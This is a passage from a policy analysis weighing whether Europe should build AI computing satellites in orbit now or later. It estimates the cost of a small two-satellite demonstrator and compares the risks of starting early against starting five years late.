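At Forethought's ground price of $37,600 per kilowatt, the gigafactories' €30 billion budget would pay for roughly 900 megawatts over five years. In orbit, it would pay for about 330 megawatts at close to today's prices, or about 740 megawatts after the large price cuts that supporters hope for. These figures are rough, since the gigafactories' actual costs will differ from Forethought's, but Europe would get almost two thirds less computing if it spent the budget in orbit now.

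Nobody has proposed moving all of the computing into orbit. A demonstrator would cost far less, so Europe could pay for one and still build all seven gigafactories. ICTjournal reports that Thales Alenia Space and Cisco want institutional as well as industrial partners, so governments may soon have to decide how much to contribute. They should first ask how large the system would be.

### What a small demonstrator would cost and teach

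EU Space's account of the workshop gives no price for a demonstrator. One guide is GIOVE-A, a 600 kg test satellite for the Galileo navigation system that ESA launched in 2005. It cost €28 million without the launch, or roughly €45 million in today's money. It secured Galileo's radio frequencies and measured the radiation in the system's planned orbit, years before Europe had to pay for the full constellation.

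A useful demonstrator for orbital computing might consist of two satellites of about 500 kg each, connected by a laser link. Each would carry eight modern GPUs, which together draw about 10 kilowatts. Vale notes that the International Space Station already uses 60-square-metre solar arrays that supply 28 kilowatts each, so one array would be ample for each satellite.

If the first satellite cost as much as GIOVE-A and the second about half as much, the two would cost nearly €70 million. Larger solar panels and radiators might add €15 million, launch €3 million to €5 million, and five years of operation €10 million. The total would be about €100 million, with a plausible range of €70 million to €150 million. The chips would probably cost less than €1 million.

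Sixteen chips are too few to measure the failure rate precisely but enough to settle a large disagreement about it. If 8% fail each year, as Meta's experience on the ground suggests, the operator should lose three or four in three years. If they last two years on average, as ESPI's model assumes, it should lose about 12. Losing three or four would leave the large stations as an option, while losing 12 would nearly rule them out.

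The satellites would also show how often chips make silent errors in orbital radiation, how well the cooling system ages and how much capacity a laser link loses to clouds. Customers could try the service, which would give Europe better evidence of demand than another market forecast. But two satellites couldn't test robotic repair, a 120-kilowatt cooling system or the cost of mass production. A good result would justify a larger test, but a gigawatt of capacity would still be several steps away.

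Europe might try to learn all this from others for free. Starcloud flew an AI chip in November 2025, Google's prototype satellite followed with four in October 2026, and SpaceX plans to have Nvidia's 72-GPU computer in orbit by the end of 2027. But companies have little reason to publish their failure rates, especially high ones. ESA or the EU could make publication a condition of their contracts, and that would be one of the best reasons to use public money.

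### What Europe loses by starting five years late

If Europe built 100 megawatts of general AI computing in orbit now, at close to today's prices, it would cost about €5.8 billion more over five years than the same computing on the ground. If Europe waits five years and prices fall as supporters hope, the extra cost drops to about €0.8 billion.

The early satellites would be near the end of their lives by then. Unlike the tunnels of a railway built too early, they burn up, so their owner would have to buy a new constellation at the same time as a latecomer. The owner would keep its experience, its customers and perhaps its radio frequencies, which have some value, but Europe could get much of the experience from a demonstrator.

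| | Orbit becomes cheaper than the ground | Orbit stays more expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Build 100 megawatts now | Pays €5.8 billion extra, gains experience and customers | Loses €5.8 billion |
| Fly a €100 million demonstrator now | Can expand sooner, with tested designs | Loses up to €100 million, keeps what helps edge computing |
| Start in five years | Loses time, some savings and some sales | Loses almost nothing |

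The savings a latecomer misses are fairly small. In Forethought's median case, orbital computing costs 7% less than computing on the ground, and in its optimistic case 19% less. For 100 megawatts, that saves about €230 million to €620 million over five years. A latecomer can still keep some of that saving by renting computing from SpaceX when the price is good.

Lost sales could matter more, and ESPI's argument about them is stronger. If orbital computing became a €27 billion market and an early start won European companies an extra tenth of it, they would sell €2.7 billion more a year. But even at a 10% profit margin, they would need more than 20 years to earn back €5.8 billion. A demonstrator is easier to justify because it costs much less. Spending €100 million on one would be worthwhile if it had just a 2% chance of stopping Europe from building a 100-megawatt system that would fail.

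The size of the American lead could change this calculation. Saillofest (2026), in *SpaceX veut lancer un million de centres de données en orbite*, reports that SpaceX aims to have 77 gigawatts of computing in orbit in 2031, which is more than all the world's data centres use today. A latecomer could hardly catch up with that. But reaching 77 gigawatts would take about 640,000 satellites like AI1, and the licence requires only 100,000 by late 2035. At SpaceX's target weight, the 640,000 satellites would weigh 1.1 million tonnes, which Starship would need about 75 years to launch at the currently cleared flight rate. SpaceX is therefore very unlikely to meet its schedule, and Europe shouldn't rush to match it.

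Europe has also succeeded as a latecomer before. The American GPS was fully operational in 1995 and Galileo offered its first services only in 2016, but Galileo gave Europe a navigation system that it controls. Arriving 20 years late would have been disastrous for a company trying to dominate the market, but it was acceptable for a government that mainly wants independence.

A delay would do more harm in edge computing. *Framtidens datacenter flyttar ut i rymden* (Colliander, 2026) reports that ESPI warned in August that Europe could lose control of its own space data while its projects remain small. Engineers have to choose a satellite's processors and laser terminals years before launch and usually can't add them afterwards. The EU's Sentinel-1 satellites, for example, are designed to last seven years and carry enough fuel for 12. If Europe postponed its decision by five years, satellites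 launched in the early 2030s without this equipment could still be sending raw images to the ground in the 2040s.
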